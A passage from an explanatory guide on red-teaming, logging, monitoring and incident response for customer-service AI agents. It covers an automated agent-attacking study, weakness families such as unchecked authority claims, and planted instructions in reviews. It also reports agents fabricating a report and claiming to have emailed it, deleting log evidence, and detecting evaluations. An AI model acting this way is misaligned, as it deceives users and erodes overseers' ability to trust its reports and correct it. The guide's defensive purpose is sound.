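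4. The shop adds customers and permissions in separate steps, so that a new problem has one likely cause. It decides beforehand what would make it go back a step.
5. The shop repeats the tests whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or a tool.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends increasing an agent's access and independence gradually and reducing them after failures. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with five other cyber security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

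Testers tend to try the combinations of tools that occur to them first, so it helps to start from a possible harm and work backwards. Jung and colleagues wrote software that does this. It records what each tool needs before it can run and what it changes, then picks a tool that could do damage and traces back through the tools that could lead to it. The resulting tests used 41.5% of the tools in their simulation, compared with 13.9% when a language model proposed the combinations. Even the better method left more than half the tools unused, so an operator should also list the tools its tests didn't use.

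A small release works only if somebody notices the failures. Suppose the agent handles 5,000 conversations in the trial period and fails in 0.1% of them, or five on average. If the shop has a one-in-five chance of noticing each failure, there is a 37% chance that it notices none and widens the release. A small group of users can also fail to push the agent hard enough. The Wall Street Journal's vending machine kept to its rules until nearly 70 journalists could message it.

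Retesting requires more than one run per attack, because a model can respond differently to the same message. If an attack works one time in five, a single test will miss it 80% of the time. The shop would have to run the attack 14 times to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose an agent passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

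(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but the test can't show that. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the shop then fixes the fault, it needs new trials. A clean result on the same trials would prove much less than it would have the first time, because the shop designed the fix to pass them.

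The trials also have to be independent. A shop might write 30 attacks and run each one 100 times. If each attack either always works or never does, the 3,000 runs count as only 30 independent trials, and the bound is close to 10% instead of 0.1%.

Even 3,000 well-chosen trials show only how the agent handles conversations like those in the test, and attackers don't pick their messages at random. Suppose one message in 100,000 would fool the agent. A random sample of 3,000 would have a 97% chance of including none of those messages. If customers also wrote at random, the agent would fail about ten times in a million conversations. But an attacker who finds a message that works will keep sending it, and may publish it.

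The agent may also behave differently in a test than in real use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, that some models have detected that they were being evaluated. Operators can make detection less likely by using realistic customer records and mixing ordinary requests in with the attacks.

### Agents that search for weaknesses

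Most automated attackers save the messages that worked. When a saved attack fails on a new model, the operator can't tell whether the weakness is gone or the wording doesn't work on that model. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that also records why each attack worked.

Its targets were Claude Code and Codex, two widely used programs that let a model edit files and run commands. The researchers ran each program in a sandbox with three models, MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and took tasks from three benchmarks, which made 18 combinations. The attacking agents used Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 and repeated this cycle:

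1. One agent writes down a suspected weakness, the condition it depends on and the evidence that would disprove it.
2. Another agent designs an attack to test the idea.
3. The software runs the attack on a fresh copy of the target, and the benchmark's own judge decides whether harm occurred.
4. Another agent reads the record of what the target did and marks the idea as confirmed, disproved or undecided.
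5. The system keeps an idea once it has at least three confirmations and few enough failures. After every ten rounds, a separate agent looks for gaps and errors in the collection.

The search found 117 weaknesses, which Mao and colleagues sorted into eight families. In the largest family, with 29 weaknesses, the target accepted a claim of authority without checking it. These weaknesses appeared in 15 of the 18 combinations. Another 23 weaknesses involved harm split into steps that each looked harmless.

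The researchers then tested the system on new tasks, with one attempt at each. It succeeded in 47.0% of them on average, compared with 32.8% for the best of five other automated methods. Its success rate was about 76% on a benchmark of harmful requests spread over several messages, and about 23% on one with instructions hidden in material for shopping and other everyday tasks.

Some of that lead came from using a stronger attacking model. With the same model as its rivals, the system tied with the best of them on one benchmark, led by one point on another and by eleven on the third. On one benchmark, attacks its makers had already published did slightly better than the new system. An operator should therefore keep its old attacks after adopting a more advanced attacking system.

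The researchers used the explanations to add a check for each family of weakness, such as verifying authority before a privileged action or examining the combined effect of several steps. Together, these checks cut the attack success rate on the benchmark of harmful requests from 76% to 35%. With the best general screen, the rate was about 14 points higher. Even 35% is too high for an agent that handles money.

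Changing the model didn't remove most of the weaknesses. On average, attacks found on one model were 88% as effective against a new model as attacks found on the new model. This supports rerunning old attacks after changing the model, as well as searching for new ones. The study didn't test customer-service agents, and its attackers could study records of the target's actions, which a shop's customers can't see.

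### Testers, competitions and bounties

People find faults that an automated attacker may not have been told to look for, and an operator can get their help in several ways.

| Method | What it does well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff or hired testers | They can inspect the code, permissions and settings | A few people have a limited range of ideas |
| Automated attackers | They can repeat thousands of attempts after every change | Harms that nobody defined in advance |
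| Public competition | Hundreds of strangers bring different methods | Faults that exist only in the operator's live system |
| Bug bounty | Researchers examine the live service, including the parts around the model | Faults before launch, and any feature that nobody bothers to examine |

Skilled testers often find simple mistakes. NVIDIA's team repeatedly found the same four: agents that anyone on the internal network could use, agents that could run any command, unrestricted network connections and readable passwords. A review of permissions could reveal all four before anyone tries to fool the model. NVIDIA's testers also found that agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to attack.

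Competitions produce far more attack attempts. The public contest on indirect prompt injection drew about 580 attempts per participant. Most shops couldn't attract hundreds of participants, but they can use the contest's results to choose a model.

Bounty programmes can uncover faults that other methods miss. Inti De Ceukelaire found one in a feature for emailing transcripts, which a test of the model's resistance to injection might not cover. But researchers report successful attacks and seldom count failed ones, so a bounty programme can't measure how often attacks succeed. If nobody reports a fault for three months, the agent might be sound or the reward might be too small.

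A small operator can sensibly start by reviewing permissions, then run automated attacks, and then pay people to attack the tools that move money or reveal data. A bounty makes sense once the operator has staff to respond to the reports.

### What to record

After launch, the operator depends on its logs. They need enough detail for someone to reconstruct an incident without asking the agent what happened.

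| Record | What the operator can work out from it |
|---|---|
| Verified account and session | Who made the request |
| Text the agent read, and its source | Where a planted instruction came from |
| Every tool call and its result | What the agent did |
| The old value of anything the agent changed | What to restore |
| Decisions by filters, limits and human reviewers | Which check failed |
| Versions of the model, system prompt and tools | Whether a recent change was responsible |

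The program that runs each tool should log the agent's calls to it, because the agent's own account can be false. In Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), someone asked an agent for a monthly safety inspection report that didn't exist. The agent invented the inspection's date and findings, supplied a link and said it had emailed a copy. A log of tool calls would have shown that it sent no email.

The agent also shouldn't be able to alter the log. In a hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an employee asks an agent to install a security update and tidy the firewall logs. The agent has permission to delete files, so it deletes evidence along with the unneeded entries. The agencies advise preventing agents from writing to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs.

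Some patterns in the records deserve attention:

- An account asks for a series of order numbers that belong to other people. Honest customers mistype a number once or twice.
- A user starts a new conversation after each refusal. NVIDIA's testers had to do this when agents stopped cooperating.
- Refund requests cluster just below the limit.
- The agent uses tools in an unfamiliar combination, such as reading many records and then sending an email.
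- Several new accounts send the same unusual sentence.

None of these signs proves an attack, and a manipulated agent may produce none of them. The agent acts under its own valid login, so each entry in the log can look legitimate. The operator also needs to know what normal use looks like, or it may overlook a theft, as METR did.

### Review by a second model

In 2025, Andon Labs had so few vending machines that its staff could read almost every customer conversation. They couldn't also read the agents' reasoning, tool calls and messages to one another, so the company used other models as reviewers.

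One group of reviewing models ran alongside the agents and reported obvious problems immediately. To save money, Andon gave each reviewer only a short stretch of messages. The stretches overlapped so that a revealing exchange wouldn't be split between two of them. The facts needed to check an agent's statement were often outside the stretch, so Andon also exported the full histories from time to time and had a reasoning model search them in much larger pieces.

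Live review can stop a threat or an insult quickly, while later review can find a customer who spent three days building up to a false claim. Andon's report shows how to arrange both, but Andon published no detection rates for either.

The joint guidance of May 2026 goes further and recommends several independent monitors that compare an agent's reports with the system's logs. Independence matters for the same reason it did with Claudius and its supervisor. A reviewing model also reads the attacker's text, so a planted instruction could influence it. The model can safely raise an alarm or pause a payment, but it shouldn't be able to approve payments.

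Close monitoring also means storing a lot of personal information about honest customers, since support logs contain addresses, complaints and sometimes medical details. Rao and colleagues list privacy among the main barriers to monitoring, and note that removing names may not be enough because the times and details of activity can identify a person. The shop can blank out card numbers before storage, restrict who may open a transcript, and delete full conversations sooner than counts and tool calls.

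It is hard to decide how soon to delete logs. The fault in Instagram's recovery system went unnoticed for 44 days, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the first two weeks of evidence. One compromise is to keep the short records of tool calls for a year and the conversations for two months, unless an investigation needs them for longer.

### When something goes wrong

Suppose a planted review gets the kettle shop's agent to change customers' delivery addresses. The agent makes 40 false changes an hour, and the shop takes three hours to notice and another half hour to stop them, so 140 customers are affected. Halving the time to notice would spare 60 customers, while halving the time to stop the changes would spare 10.

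The shop's code should have a switch for each tool and one for the whole agent. Adding a line to the system prompt is not a substitute for these switches. Turning off the address tool stops the damage and still lets customers trace parcels. If the shop doesn't know which tool is responsible, it should turn off the whole agent.

Next, the shop cancels any jobs the agent has scheduled and revokes its logins and keys. It should then try an old key to confirm that it no longer works, because Beede found that disconnecting an agent doesn't always end its access. The shop should also copy the logs and the hostile review for the investigation. It then has to remove the review and any notes the agent saved from it, or the attack will resume when the agent restarts.

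The shop can easily undo the changes only if it kept the old values. It can then restore each address, unless the customer has since corrected it. A parcel that has left the warehouse is harder to recover, and the shop can't recall an email it has sent. It can make more actions reversible by delaying them, for example by holding parcels for a few hours after a change of address.

Customers still need help while an agent is off, so the shop has to decide in advance who will answer them. Andon's agents relied on staff to pay refunds. When the staff didn't respond for a while, the agent acting as chief executive filled its notes with talk of a nuclear payment crisis and created a stream of useless tasks. When an agent is off, ordinary code should show customers a fixed message with a phone number and put each request in a queue for staff.

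The shop then tells the people affected what happened, what it has fixed and what they should check. The law may require it to notify a regulator. Good logs let it contact the right 140 people, which Meta couldn't be sure of doing after the Instagram takeovers. After that, the shop should add the attack to its tests and bring the agent back in stages.

A company can rehearse for an attack in an afternoon by planting a harmless instruction in a test review and timing its response. Many companies probably haven't done this. NIST (2026) lists a workshop talk by Robert Saul, who manages incident response for customers of Amazon's cloud service, on how organisations are deploying AI faster than they update their response plans.

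### What official guidance rests on

The joint guidance covers most of this section's subjects and gives dozens of recommendations, but it doesn't measure how much any of them helps, and its examples are invented scenarios. The agencies write that the limits of current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They therefore advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. A support agent that reads home addresses and pays refunds arguably already does more than they advise.

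The agencies refer operators to threat lists from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes common security risks in software. A shop can use such a list to think of bad outcomes, but not to estimate how likely they are. The agencies warn that OWASP's 2025 list for language models doesn't fully cover attacks specific to agents. OWASP has since issued a separate list for agents.

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Their work is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult. Practitioners reported that there were no agreed standards for monitoring, and one participant said the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that ordinary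 security principles still apply to agents but need adapting, and that people want help applying them.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is an unfinished project to adapt the agency's standard catalogue of security controls to AI systems. (NIST changed "AI" to "Super Intelligence" in the title in October 2026, after an executive order required the new term.) The versions for single agents and groups of agents were still proposals at that point. NIST has also planned separate work on responding to attacks against AI systems and on responding to misuse and malfunctions.

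Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has gone further in a standard for government agencies, asking them to test agents against attackers, monitor them continuously, and build in ways to stop them and restore a safe state. These practices are established for other software, and the reasons for them apply at least as strongly to agents that strangers can manipulate. Direct evidence from agents is scarcer, but it includes the network limits that slowed NVIDIA's testers and the purchase approvals at Andon.

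The lack of measurements is hardest on small operators. Unlike a bank, a kettle shop can't afford to adopt every recommendation, and the guidance gives it little basis for deciding which to pay for first. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), which reviewed the comments that companies and others sent to NIST, notes that compliance costs are a heavier burden for smaller firms. Only one of those comments, from a trade association for app developers, directly raised the effect on competition.
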